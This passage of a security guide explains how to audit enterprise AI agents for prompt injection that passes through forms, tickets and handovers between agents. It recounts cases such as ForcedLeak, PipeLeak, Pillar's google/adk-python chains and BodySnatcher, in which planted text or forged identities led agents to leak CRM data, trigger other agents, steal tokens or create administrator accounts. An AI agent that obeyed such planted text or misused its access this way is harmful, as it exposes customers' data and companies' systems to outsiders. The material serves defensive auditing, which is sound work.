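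The planted text took effect only when an employee later used the agent to work on the lead (Apostol, 2025, *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*). The employee only had to do their normal work, and the attacker did not need to be online at the time.

The last column of the inventory lists what the agent could reach. The agent could read CRM data and include images from other websites in its output, which was a dangerous combination. According to Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk*, the planted text made the agent put CRM data into the request for an image. Whoever runs the server that receives the request can read that data. Salesforce limited the domains these requests could go to, but the registration of one approved domain had expired. Noma's researchers registered it for about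 five dollars, and the request then passed the check and went to their domain.

Salesforce required Agentforce to use a list of Trusted URLs by 8 September, before Noma published its findings on 25 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce also re-secured the expired domain. A Salesforce spokesperson told Salesforce Ben that the patches prevent agents' output from going to untrusted URLs.

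Unlike a filter, this fix does not depend on the attacker's wording, but strangers can still write in the description box, and an agent may still read what they write. A Salesforce customer should therefore keep that field in its inventory and look for ways for data to leave that the list does not cover, such as a tool that sends email. The expired domain is also a reason to check, on any platform, that the company or its vendor still owns every domain on its approved lists.

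In ForcedLeak, one agent read the lead, collected the data and produced the image request, so the case is not second-order prompt injection. It is better evidence about the entry point, because Noma needed only a public form, whereas Costello's attacker needed an account that could file tickets.

### Capsule Security's findings in 2026

Seven months after ForcedLeak, another security company, Capsule Security, found that forms could still carry instructions to agents in both Agentforce and Copilot Studio. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's collection of AI incidents, records these findings and the patches by Salesforce and Microsoft.

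The Salesforce flaw, which Capsule called PipeLeak, began with a public lead form, as ForcedLeak did. Claw Times reports that the attacker needed no login and that the hijacked agent retrieved CRM data through a function named GetLeadsInformation. The Microsoft flaw, ShareLeak, used forms in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes prompts in form fields that could override an agent's intended task and make it send data to an attacker's server.

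Microsoft gave ShareLeak a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Capsule called this highly unusual for prompt injection in a platform for building agents. Customers can use the number to confirm that Microsoft has fixed its part, but even after the patch they still need the inventory to find which of their own forms feed an agent.

Neither flaw appears to have crossed from one agent to another. In the account of PipeLeak, the agent that read the form called the CRM function itself, and the reports of ShareLeak also describe an attack on a single agent. These are secondhand reports of Capsule's work and may have left out a handover, but they don't demonstrate an attack between agents. PipeLeak does support the concern about Salesforce's earlier fix, because a lead submitted by a stranger could still steer an agent after Salesforce had blocked the route ForcedLeak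 used to send data out.

### A filled-in inventory

The inventory below belongs to an invented company that runs a help desk and a CRM system, with agents in both.

| Field | Who can write to it | Agent that reads it, and for whom | What that agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead description | Anyone, through the website form | Sales assistant, for a sales representative | Every lead and contact the representative can open; outgoing email |
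| Ticket description | Any employee through the portal; anyone by email | Triage agent, for an administrator | Every ticket; other agents in its team |
| Customer display name | Any customer who registers | Accounts agent, for an account manager | The manager's customers, with their orders and invoices; a tool that issues refunds |
| Browser type in the web log | Anyone who loads a page | Operations agent, on a nightly schedule | All server logs; change requests, through a service account |
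| Ticket summary | Triage agent, working from the ticket description | Reporting agent, for department heads | All summaries; a weekly email to managers |
| Ticket priority | Any employee, from a menu of five values | Triage agent, for an administrator | The same as for the ticket description |

The lead description should come first because a stranger can write it, and the sales assistant can both read customer data and email it out. A list of trusted URLs would not prevent that. The quickest fix is to remove the assistant's email tool or limit it to preparing drafts that the representative sends.

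A hurried audit would probably miss the ticket summary, because only software writes to it directly. But an outsider can email the help desk, the triage agent can include a sentence from that email in the summary, and the reporting agent then reads it as the company's own text. "Anyone" therefore belongs in the second column of that row too.

The display name and browser type are short values, so a strict length limit helps more there than on a ticket description. The same powerful agent reads the priority field and the ticket description, but the priority comes from a fixed menu, which leaves no room for an instruction. The priority field needs no further work as long as the platform also enforces the menu on tickets that arrive by email or import.

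The ticket description is the hardest row to judge. The triage agent's own tools only read tickets, so the danger comes from the "other agents in its team". Until the company knows which agents those are and what each can do, it should treat the ticket description as seriously as the lead description.

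## Map which agents can call which others

The invented company could not rank its ticket description with confidence because the triage agent that reads it can pass work to other agents. The company needs a map of those handovers to find out how far a stranger's email could travel. This map is usually a directed graph, in which each agent is a point and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can make the second act. The arrows are needed because a triage agent may be able to call a records agent that cannot call it back.

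The auditor then marks the agents that read text from outsiders, which the inventory already lists, and the agents that hold a harmful tool, meaning one that changes access rights, moves money or sends data out of the company. Second-order prompt injection can happen only if there is a route along the arrows from an agent that reads outsiders' text to an agent with a harmful tool.

### Where the arrows come from

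Links between agents sit in different parts of a company's configuration, so an auditor who looks in only one place will miss some.

An orchestrator that discovers agents creates links between them that nobody explicitly set up. On ServiceNow, the auditor therefore draws arrows in both directions between every pair of discoverable agents in a team, including teams that the default settings create.

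A configured connection is a link that a person added, usually by picking one agent from a list in another agent's settings. It runs one way, and the platform records it, though perhaps only on the calling agent's side.

A trigger starts an agent when something happens, such as an email arriving or a record changing. One agent's output can therefore start another agent without a direct call between them. This link doesn't appear in either agent's tool list, so the auditor has to read the platform's automation rules to find it. An arrow for it belongs on the map, as does one between two agents when the later one runs on a schedule but reads what the earlier one wrote. For example, the company's reporting agent reads the triage agent's summaries.

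A call across products uses a shared protocol. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes how agents reach tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) standardizes how they find one another and delegate tasks. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* presented A2A as a complement to MCP that would let agents coordinate across a customer's business applications. *Protocols in Production*, from the newsletter AI Central, gives the example of a support agent that uses MCP to fetch a customer's account history, then uses A2A to hand the case to a billing agent that can issue a refund.

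Business platforms have begun to support such calls. Salesforce has built an MCP client into Agentforce, so its agents can connect without custom code to any server that follows the standard. Workday's *Building Enterprise Intelligence* quotes a vice president, Dean Arnold, on the plan to offer the platform's functions through both protocols. If a company uses several such products, a route may start in one vendor's console and end in another's, and neither console will show all of it.

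A2A also lets agents discover others outside the company's own platform. According to IBM's *What are AI agent protocols?*, a client agent looks up remote agents to find the best fit for a task. It uses Agent Cards, which AI Central describes as files that list what an agent can do, what input it accepts and where to reach it. If another company runs the remote agent, an outsider wrote its card, so the card belongs in the inventory of fields too. A2A has supported signed cards since version 0.3. A signature can confirm who issued a card, but that issuer can still put an instruction in the description.

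The server at the other end of an MCP link can be hard to check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the vendor Ox Security found a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. If a company cannot find out who runs a server, it should mark that server as both a source of outsiders' text and a way for data to leave.

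### Searching the map

Suppose the invented company finds that its agents are linked. The records agent can change group membership, the mailing agent can write to every customer, and the payment company's agent can change the bank account that receives a refund.

| From | To | Kind of link | Where the auditor finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | Records agent (and back) | Discovery | Team settings |
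| Triage agent | Reporting agent | Trigger, on a schedule | The reporting agent's read tool |
| Records agent | Accounts agent | Trigger | A rule that runs when a customer record changes |
| Sales assistant | Mailing agent | Configured connection | The sales assistant's settings |
| Accounts agent | Payment company's agent | Call across products (A2A) | The accounts agent's list of remote agents |

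To see what a ticket description can reach, the auditor searches outward from the triage agent:

1. Write the triage agent on a list.
2. Add every agent that an arrow from the triage agent leads to, here the records agent and the reporting agent.
3. Repeat this for each agent just added. The records agent adds the accounts agent. Its arrow back to the triage agent adds nothing, because the triage agent is already on the list, and the reporting agent has no outgoing arrows.
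4. The accounts agent adds the payment company's agent, and as far as the company knows, that agent calls nobody.
5. Stop when the list no longer grows, and look up the tools of every agent on it.

A stranger's email to the help desk could therefore cause a refund to go to the wrong bank account. The triage agent and the accounts agent are on different teams, and nobody connected them on purpose. The ticket description should now rank equally with the lead description.

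This procedure is a breadth-first search. Each agent joins the list once, so a short script can handle hundreds of agents. The auditor should also note which agent led to each new one, because reading those notes backwards gives the route: payment company's agent, accounts agent, records agent, triage agent.

The search finds a shortest route to each agent, but other routes may exist, so the company has to run it again after cutting a link. An auditor who needs every route can have the script list all routes that visit no agent twice, but the list grows very quickly on a densely connected team.

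An attack may fail even if the map shows a route for it. The refund attack works only if the records agent writes the planted text into a customer record and the accounts agent then obeys it. The map therefore overstates the danger, but this is safer than missing an arrow, which would lead the company to trust an agent that strangers can reach.

### Connected Agents in Copilot Studio

Microsoft unveiled Connected Agents for Copilot Studio at its Build 2025 developer conference. Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents, examined the feature in *Connected Agents*, and the trade press covered the findings that December.

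When an agent's owner switches the feature on, every other agent in the same environment can call that agent or use the knowledge sources, tools and topics (prepared conversations) that the owner shares. An environment is a container in which a company keeps apps and agents under common policies. To use a shared agent, someone adds it in their own agent's settings, where they can also rewrite the description that the orchestrator uses to decide when to call it.

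Zenity found that the setting was on by default for new agents and that Copilot Studio gave owners no way to see which agents had connected to theirs. When another agent called a shared agent, the call appeared in the calling agent's log but not in the shared agent's activity tab.

Zenity then built a customer support agent with a tool that sent email from the owner's mailbox, since replies to customers had to come from the support address. In the scenario, an employee who is about to leave and wants to cause trouble builds another agent, adds the support agent to it and sends emails that appear to come from the company. Zenity writes that a guest user could do the same, and that putting an agent like the employee's on a public chat with no login would let anyone on the internet send such emails.

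Zenity's attacker has access to the environment and starts an agent they built themselves, so scanning tickets for planted instructions doesn't stop the attack. Controlling who may create and connect agents helps prevent it, and is easier to enforce than a rule about what a sentence means.

The case also changes what belongs on the map. For planted text, the auditor needs the connections that exist now, because an instruction in a ticket usually cannot add one. For a malicious insider, the auditor needs every connection the settings permit, including those from agents nobody has built yet. On ServiceNow the two sets are nearly the same, because discovery can use any permitted connection immediately. In Copilot Studio a person has to add each connection, so a company may have few actual connections and many permitted ones.

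An attacker can still use the same shared agent in a planted-text attack. If an honest colleague connects a public-facing agent to the support agent, a stranger's message to the public-facing agent can reach the email tool.

Press coverage made the evidence sound stronger than it was. Underhill (2025), in *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors*, writes that Zenity confirmed the problem was "not just a theoretical issue". Zenity itself describes a "risky scenario" and a "POC" (proof of concept), and reports no attack on a real company. Underhill also writes that ordinary monitoring fails to capture the abuse, which is true of the shared agent's activity tab but overlooks the calling agent's log. Zenity advises owners to treat any agent with the setting on as "accessible to the entire internet anonymously", which is a cautious rule because the setting itself opens an agent only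 to its environment.

In its post, Zenity recommends a product it sells that shows the missing connections, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, as AppOmni does in the ServiceNow attack. Neither Zenity nor Underhill reports a reply from Microsoft. Microsoft's security post on ten common mistakes in setting up Copilot Studio agents covers oversharing, missing authentication and tools that run with their maker's credentials, but not Connected Agents. Microsoft may have changed the default since Zenity's tests. An administrator can find out by creating a new agent and looking at the setting under "Generative AI", then checking older agents one by one, since a new default may not apply to them.

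Zenity is also somewhat unclear about who can make a connection. It describes the setting as open to all agents in the environment, but also says that colleagues with "Editor" permission on an agent can connect their own agents to it. An auditor can settle this at a given company by trying to connect from an ordinary account with no rights over the target agent.

An auditor can find the calls that agents' owners cannot see by checking which agents each agent calls. Microsoft's Power Platform Inventory lists the agents in all of a company's environments. The auditor opens each agent, notes which others it calls, and then groups the results by the agent being called. Unused agents belong on the map too, because Microsoft warns that a published agent can still be called after everyone has stopped using it. Environments are the natural boundary on this platform, so moving an agent that handles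 payments into its own environment removes many permitted links at once.

### Protocol pivoting

Routes across products got attention in October 2026 under the name "protocol pivoting", a term the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had introduced that May in a preprint, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026). He defines it as a multi-step attack in which someone gets in through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols and reaches something available only through another. On the map, this is a route that changes protocol along the way.

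Syed (2026) took the idea to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, in a draft dated June and titled *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*. The draft is an individual submission with no formal standing.

The October news came from an update Mohiuddin published himself. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Mohiuddin had found the same kind of flaw in MCP servers run or published by Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang, and that all five had fixed it. Mohiuddin said five US federal servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still had open findings.

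The flaw was server-side request forgery, in which an MCP server sends a request to an address supplied by an agent without checking where it leads. Whoever steers the agent can then make the server contact systems inside the company's network. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases would follow a redirect to an internal address. *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, notes that the crafted path could come from an attacker or from a malicious prompt carried in data. Google added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents, and only one checked the address against an approved list.

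A Russian news report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* ("AI agents can pass malicious commands to each other through MCP"), describes the work in terms that amount to second-order prompt injection, with the receiving agent obeying because it trusts a colleague inside the company. But the fixes Stanciuc describes concern how servers handle addresses. They confirm that a steered agent could have misused those servers, but not that one agent recruited another at Google or JPMorgan. The flaws also varied widely in severity. Google's scored 8 out of 10, while iXBT gives 2.7 for another that Mohiuddin found in a tool from the security company Rapid7.

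According to iXBT, Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. He is right about the cause, since sending a request through a different protocol adds no new weakness to the model. A company that already checks what its agents accept from one another doesn't need a separate defence against protocol pivoting.

The term is still a useful reminder to check routes that change protocol, because they usually cross from one team's responsibility to another's. Mohiuddin's server findings also matter for the map, apart from the argument over the name. If a server will contact any address, the agents that use it can reach every internal service the server can reach, even though nobody configured those routes. The auditor should draw these routes as arrows until the flaw is fixed, and should start each arrow from the particular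 tool, since JPMorgan's server had the flaw in one tool but not in another.

### Splitting agents into teams

The simplest way to remove many arrows at once is to split agents into smaller teams, so that agents in one team cannot find those in another. A team of *n* agents that can all call one another has *n* × (*n* − 1) arrows. Splitting ten agents from one team into five teams of two therefore reduces the arrows from 10 × 9 = 90 to 5 × 2 = 10.

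An attacker needs only one bad pair, so cutting the connections from 90 to 10 can remove much less than eight-ninths of the risk. Suppose that three of the ten agents read outsiders' text, two others hold harmful tools, and the other five do neither. If the company pairs the agents at random, there is about a 57% chance that at least one reader is paired with an agent that holds harmful tools.

One of the two agents with a harmful tool has a 1/9 chance of being paired with the other, which keeps both away from the readers. It has a 5/9 chance of being paired with one of the five harmless agents, and the other agent with a harmful tool then has a 4/7 chance of also getting a harmless partner. The chance of a safe split is therefore 1/9 + (5/9 × 4/7) = 3/7, and the chance of an unsafe one is 4/7.

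Companies usually group agents that work together, which may be riskier than grouping them at random. For example, a triage agent that cannot save its results would naturally be paired with a records agent that can. With the map, a company could instead form five pairs with no dangerous combination by putting the two agents with harmful tools together and giving each reader a harmless partner. The five pairs would have 10 arrows however the agents were paired.

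Counting arrows also misses routes that pass through other agents. The table compares the number of arrows with the number of ordered pairs in which the first agent can reach the second by any route.

| Ten agents arranged as | Arrows | Pairs joined by some route |
|---|---|---|
| One team of ten | 90 | 90 |
| Two teams of five | 40 | 40 |
| Five teams of two | 10 | 10 |
| A line, each calling only the next | 9 | 45 |

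The line has the fewest arrows, yet the agent at its start can reach all nine others. Triggers and configured connections between teams produce such lines, and the invented company had one from the triage agent to the payment company. The figure to track for each agent that reads outsiders' text is how many agents with tools that can do harm it can reach. For most of these readers, the target is zero. Splitting doesn't help when one agent both reads a stranger's text and holds the harmful tool, as in ForcedLeak.

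Splitting also adds manual work. If the company cuts the link between AI Central's support agent and its billing agent, an employee has to transfer each refund case by hand. The company may be tempted to give the support agent the refund tool instead. The map would look simpler, but the attack would be easier because planted text would have to manipulate only one agent.

Zenity makes the case for reusing agents in its post before discussing the risks. A developer who has carefully set up one agent to send official email would rather connect other agents to it than repeat the work, just as programmers avoid copying code. If five teams each have their own copy, someone has to correct a mistake five times, and an auditor has to review the permissions on five email tools.

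How much a company loses by removing links between agents depends on which ones its staff rely on. It can find this out beforehand by logging the handovers between agents for a month or two. It can then remove the links that no legitimate task used, after asking whether any of them serve a quarterly or annual job. It needs to decide individually on the links that staff do use.

In the invented company, removing the rule that starts the accounts agent whenever a customer record changes would cause the least disruption, because an account manager can start that agent when needed. The triage agent calls the records agent every day, but only to save a ticket's category. The company could instead give the triage agent a tool that can only set a ticket's category from a fixed menu. It could then remove the records agent from the team, and a stranger's ticket could no longer lead to a change in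 group membership.

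## Establish whose authority each agent uses

After a company removes the links between agents that it doesn't need, it still has the ones its staff use every day. What an outsider's text can do through those links depends partly on the account each agent acts under. An agent on a business platform usually acts as the user who invoked it, with the stored credentials of the person who built it (its maker), or under its own account. One chain of agents can combine these options, because platforms set the option separately for each agent and sometimes for each tool.

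### Acting as the invoking user

By default, Now Assist agents run as the user who invokes them. ServiceNow labels this "dynamic user" in the settings and also calls it user impersonation in its documentation.

When an agent runs with the permissions of the person asking, an employee who can't open the salary table can't open it through the agent either. Planted text gets around this protection because the agent acts on the attacker's text with someone else's permissions. A planted ticket that gains the attacker almost nothing when a new help-desk worker handles it can expose a restricted ticket when an administrator does, as in Costello's test.

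A company can therefore reduce what an attacker gains, without changing the agent, by having people with few access rights process text from outsiders. An administrator who has to triage tickets can do so from a second account that has only a help-desk role.

Role masking, which limits the roles an agent may inherit, achieves much the same through configuration, but auditors should look for exemptions. According to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*, an administrator with elevated access can exempt an agent by ticking "allow all roles" in the Agent Access Role Configurations table. The agent may then inherit all of its user's roles.

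According to ServiceNow, the "user" that invokes an agent and passes on its identity can be an automated trigger, a workflow or a parent agent. If an agent starts whenever a record changes, the auditor has to find out which account the trigger supplies.

### Acting with the maker's credentials

In Copilot Studio, the maker of an agent can let a tool sign in to another service with the maker's own login, which Microsoft calls author authentication or maker-provided credentials. Microsoft warns that everyone who uses the agent then inherits the maker's permissions on that service.

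Makers often have an ordinary reason for letting an agent use their credentials. Duffy (2026), writing on a Microsoft support forum, had read-only access to ServiceNow and wanted everyone who used his agent to be able to ask questions about the data there through his access. A coworker showed him the setting for maker-provided credentials, and so one employee in effect decided that every user of his agent could read the ServiceNow data he could.

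An agent that uses maker credentials follows planted text with its maker's rights, no matter who starts it, so assigning the ticket queue to people with few rights doesn't help. An attacker who can use the agent often doesn't need planted text. BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* gives the example of a bot that answers questions about Jira, a work-tracking system, in a Slack workspace that includes guest subcontractors. A subcontractor without a Jira account can get Jira information by asking the bot. Planted text extends the same access to people who can't reach the bot but can write something it reads.

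Microsoft recommends author authentication only for low-risk tools or where access to the service is implicit, such as looking up a support phone number by postcode or fetching a weather forecast. Makers commonly use it more widely. One reason may be that some channels can't support user authentication for tools. The same Microsoft page lists the demo website, mobile apps and Azure Bot Service channels among them.

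Sources disagree about whose credentials Copilot Studio tools use by default. BeyondTrust found that Copilot Studio "often" selects maker credentials when someone sets up a tool, while its researcher Simon Maxwell-Stewart simply called them the default in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*. Microsoft's security post describes author authentication as the default for certain tools, but a few lines later it states that tools use the end user's credentials by default. The default may differ between tools or may have changed, so an auditor can't infer the setting from any of these statements.

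Administrators can now forbid maker credentials. The option became generally available on 25 August 2026, according to a Microsoft notice reposted by the IT firm itelio. It is off by default, and administrators can turn it on for an environment or group of environments. Microsoft warns in its guide that the change applies immediately to every tool of every agent there, including existing ones, and that users will start to see sign-in prompts.

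The change also breaks agents that run on a schedule or in the background, such as nightly jobs, because nobody is present to sign in. Microsoft has begun to address this with triggers that run with an end user's credentials, due in preview on 30 July 2026, according to another notice copied by itelio. In the meantime, a company can move its background agents into a separate environment and forbid maker credentials everywhere else.

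### Acting under an account of its own

ServiceNow's alternative to the dynamic user is the "AI user", a dedicated account with fixed roles. Copilot Studio agents also have an identity in Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in system. BeyondTrust found that the agents can use this identity either on a user's behalf or on their own in the background.

When an agent runs as an AI user, planted text gains the same rights whoever starts the agent, which can be better or worse than the other arrangements. An account that can only read tickets and set their category limits the damage even when an administrator starts the agent. But ServiceNow's stated reason for choosing an AI user is often to give the agent more rights than the person asking has. Its documentation describes an agent that needs elevated privileges and would fail with that person's rights. Like Hardy's compiler, an agent running as an AI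 user can then do things for people that they couldn't do themselves.

Role masking doesn't protect an AI user either, because the agent receives all the account's roles. In a chain, the account can also hide the person who started it. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* sets out the order of checks:

1. The platform checks the invoking user's roles against the workflow's access rule.
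2. If the workflow runs as a dynamic user, its mask removes any roles not on the approved list.
3. The platform checks the agent's access rule against the roles the workflow is running with.
4. The agent's own mask then narrows those roles further, unless the agent runs as an AI user.
5. The platform checks any access rule on the tool against the roles the agent is running with. Some tools can apply one more mask.

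Suppose a help-desk worker starts a workflow that runs as an AI user with a payroll role, and the workflow calls an agent that only payroll staff may invoke. At the third check, the platform finds the payroll role on the workflow's AI user and allows the call, even though the worker could not have invoked that agent directly.

### Finding out which arrangement applies

An auditor can start with the settings. In ServiceNow, each agent's guided setup includes a choice between dynamic user and AI user, and each workflow has its own setting. Ordinary script calls can skip access rules, so a script tool may read more than the identity in the settings is allowed to. Chen recommends that scripts use the GlideRecordSecure function instead.

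In Copilot Studio, the auditor has to open every tool, because one agent can use the user's login for one service and the maker's for another. The setting is called "credentials to use" and is under "Additional details". Microsoft also publishes searches for its Defender security product, including "AI Agents – Published Agents with Author Authentication" and "AI Agents – MCP Tool with Maker Credentials", that find agents using the maker's login across a company.

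A short test then shows whether the settings describe what happens:

1. Create a test user with very few rights, and a harmless record that this user cannot open.
2. Sign in as the test user and ask the agent to read the record. If it succeeds, the agent is using someone else's authority.
3. Ask the agent to write something, and look in the system that received the change for the account that made it.
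4. Repeat with an administrator's account. If the agent can now do more, at least some of its rights come from the invoking user.

ServiceNow can record a transaction under the agent's name even when the agent used the rights of the logged-in user, so the auditor can't tell from the logged name alone whose authority the agent used. The auditor should run the test for every tool and each way of starting the agent, since a scheduled run may use a different account from a chat.

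| Whose authority the agent uses | What planted text can use | Who bears the risk | What to change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoking user | The rights of whoever starts the agent on that record | That person, whose session does the damage, and the people whose records they can open | The roles the agent may inherit, and who handles outsiders' text |
| Maker | The maker's rights in the connected service, whoever starts the agent | The maker, whose login does the damage, and everyone whose data that login reaches | The tool's credentials setting |
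| The agent's own account | The same fixed rights every time | The owners of every record the account can open, who may never have heard of the agent | The account's roles |

### The bot that counted as a collaborator

In a 2026 case on GitHub, an agent's account carried authority that nobody meant the agent to use. The case involved google/adk-python, the public repository for the Python version of Google's Agent Development Kit. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code) there. *I'll Just Call You*, a report for the security company Pillar Security (Lisichkin, 2026), describes two ways a stranger could have used one of the repository's agents to start another.

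Google's first agent sorted incoming pull requests, using tools to read them, add labels and post comments. It commented as adk-bot, an ordinary user account with collaborator status, which meant the repository's owners had given it rights in the project. The agent signed in with a personal access token, a password-like string that lets software act through a user's account.

A second agent, built on Google's Gemini model, reviewed code and carried out other requests. It started when someone with a recognized role in the project, such as a collaborator, posted a comment beginning "@gemini-cli", and it took the rest of the comment as its instructions. Outsiders could not start it directly, but the sorting agent read their pull requests and commented as a collaborator. An outsider could therefore start and instruct the second agent by getting the sorting agent to post a comment beginning "@gemini-cli".

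Lisichkin tested this on a copy of the setup, using one of his own accounts in place of adk-bot. At first the model ignored his planted text. He then made the pull request appear to follow the project's contribution rules. He included a test plan and a note that changes in this area went through an automated review, which the triage agent was supposed to start by posting a comment. The agent posted the comment, and the second workflow ran with his instructions. He had reason to think the live agent could also be steered, because another researcher had already made it print a marker phrase in a public pull request.

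In this first chain, the sorting agent could do little more than comment, but the second workflow treated its comments as instructions from a collaborator. The second agent's settings did not restrict which built-in tools it could use, which let Lisichkin run commands and take the token GitHub had issued for the job. That token could not push code, but it could edit other people's comments and submit reviews, which was enough for him to fabricate a convincing record of an approved change.

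Days later Google added another pair of agents to the repository. One analysed each new issue and posted its analysis as adk-bot. The other wrote a fix and opened a pull request whenever an owner, member or collaborator commented "/adk-issue-fix". Text in a stranger's issue could make the first agent post that command, which again passed the check because it came from adk-bot. The script behind both agents was meant to restrict them to a few permitted commands, but planted text could still make them run arbitrary code. Pillar's video shows text in an issue being used to steal adk-bot's token. The job that wrote fixes also held a Google API key and a key to a Google Cloud service account.

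The Hacker News separately examined the configuration and found that the analysing job had held the same three credentials. This complicates Pillar's account, in which a weak public agent reaches a strong private one. An attacker who could run code in the first job might have stolen the token without involving the second, although the handover did give the attacker a job designed to change code.

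### What remained unproven, and Google's reply

Nobody has shown that an attacker could have changed the released software. Lisichkin did not know the scopes of adk-bot's token, meaning the operations it permitted, and so could not tell whether it allowed a push to the main branch. The workflow file declared write access to the repository, but this applied only to the token GitHub generates for each job, and the workflow used adk-bot's token instead. An auditor who read only the declared permissions could therefore have overestimated or underestimated the workflow's access.

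Google later told Pillar that the service account could use Vertex AI, its cloud service for AI models, in a project dedicated to managing GitHub. Google did not disclose any wider permissions. The Hacker News asked Google about the token and any evidence of exploitation, and asked Pillar which environment it had used for its demonstration. Neither company had replied by publication. The demonstrations do not show that anyone else carried out an attack or that any release was compromised. The distributed Python package had no flaw.

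In a patch dated 9 June 2026, four days after Pillar reported the second chain, Google deleted the three workflows that analysed issues and pull requests and wrote fixes. Google explained in its note on the change that the workflows processed untrusted content with broad repository credentials. On 2 July Pillar confirmed that the workflows were gone but noted that adk-bot's token was still broadly scoped. Google confirmed the fix on 21 July. Removing the workflows stopped the attack but also removed the automation.

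Google's reward panel gave Pillar credit but no money for the first report. It reasoned that a maintainer still had to merge the malicious change, and that it doesn't pay for reports of supply-chain compromises that need social engineering (deceiving a person). Google argued in July that the second report's impact was lower than it looked because code passes through an internal import and review before it reaches the codebase. The panel had not ruled on that report when Pillar published on 3 August.

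Google's argument is reasonable for released code, and Lisichkin himself credits Google's review rules with keeping the repository safe. The argument is weaker for the second chain, because stealing the credentials did not require deceiving anyone, and code review does not stop someone from using a stolen cloud key directly.

### Pillar's claim to be first

Pillar, which sells security for AI systems, calls this the first practical, real-world case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The ServiceNow research is an obvious earlier candidate. The Hacker News reported it almost nine months before Pillar published, and Costello's planted text also made one agent recruit another.

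The claim holds only in a narrow sense. Costello tested agents he had deployed himself, so he showed that a widely sold product could behave this way but did not identify a company whose agents were exposed. Pillar found a vulnerable pair in a named organisation's live repository, so it can fairly say that it found the weakness in production. It then tested the first chain in its own laboratory, and it is not clear from the public record where it ran the second. Neither team has shown that a criminal has exploited such a weakness.

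The ADK case also differs from the ServiceNow research in how the agents were connected. Costello's agents found each other through a feature built for that purpose, while Google's were linked only by a trigger, because one agent wrote comments and comments started the other's workflow.

### CVE-2025-12420: a forged identity

BodySnatcher, another ServiceNow flaw, also let a stranger run an administrator's agents. News reports have discussed it alongside second-order prompt injection, but it had a different cause. Costello found this flaw too and described it for AppOmni.

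ServiceNow lets outside chat programs such as Slack pass messages to its assistant. Each connection needs a secret to prove which program is calling, and a way to match chat users to ServiceNow accounts. When ServiceNow added connections for AI agents, it shipped them with the same secret on every customer's system. These connections also matched people to accounts by email address alone, without a second factor such as a code from a phone. Anyone who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could send messages as that administrator.

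Costello judged that this alone was useful for little more than phishing support staff. It became critical because the same route could start AI agents. In his demonstration, he told the Record Management agent to create a new account and give it the administrator role, and it did. The platform treated his instruction as a direct order from an administrator, so he didn't need to deceive the agent.

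The agent's tool for creating records ran in supervised mode, so it asked for confirmation first. The replies went elsewhere, so the attacker never saw the question, but they could wait a few seconds and send an approval under the same forged name. Asking a user to confirm gives no protection when the system mistakes the attacker for that user.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed its hosted systems a week later. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public catalogue entry, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and records no known exploitation. Companies that host ServiceNow on their own systems had to install the update themselves. The Hacker News lists the first fixed versions as 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API.

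Costello found that an active agent could run through this route even if nobody had deployed it to a chat channel, so even with the patch, switching off an unused agent is safer than leaving it active but unpublished. He also reports that the Record Management agent's tool could create records in any table, which may explain how the tickets he planted earlier could assign roles. AppOmni writes that ServiceNow removed the agent after the report, but ServiceNow's documentation from August 2026 still describes one with that name. Administrators of patched systems should also check whether it is present and which tables it can write to.

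### Check who composed the command

Stronger authentication would have stopped BodySnatcher, and Costello recommends requiring a second factor whenever a system links an outside user to an account. It would not have helped in google/adk-python, because authentication verifies who sent a command, not who wrote it. The check there correctly confirmed that adk-bot had posted the command and was a collaborator, but a stranger had supplied the text.

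For an audit, a gate is any rule that starts work or grants permission because of who wrote something. A gate might act on comments that contain a command word, accept emailed orders only from employees, or run a workflow when a manager changes a record's status. The auditor lists the accounts that can pass each gate and checks whether an agent writes under any of them. If that agent also reads text from outsiders, an outsider may be able to pass the gate.

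Suppose the invented company sends a refund when someone in the finance group writes "refund approved" on a customer's record. If the records agent belongs to that group under its own account, the company can remove it. For repositories, Pillar similarly recommends separate identities for bots and an authorisation signal that untrusted text cannot produce, such as a button that only a signed-in person can press.

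Removing the agent's account from the group doesn't work if the agent acts as the user who invoked it. When a finance manager asks the records agent to tidy up a customer's details, planted text could make it write "refund approved" with the manager's own rights, and the manager belongs in the group. A rule that refuses text written by an agent would catch this, but only if the platform gives the rule both the user's name and the agent's. ServiceNow's transaction records can include the agent's name, but that information may not reach the rule. Token exchange, in which an agent trades the user's token for one that names both the user and the agent, can carry it to other systems.

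## Limit the authority that passes from one agent to the next

An agent that delegates work to another agent usually has to pass on some proof of authority too. *Delegation Without Trust*, which examined common agent frameworks, describes the usual practice as giving the first agent one broad credential, which it passes unchanged to every agent and tool that follows. The last agent then has as much authority as the first, however small its part of the task.

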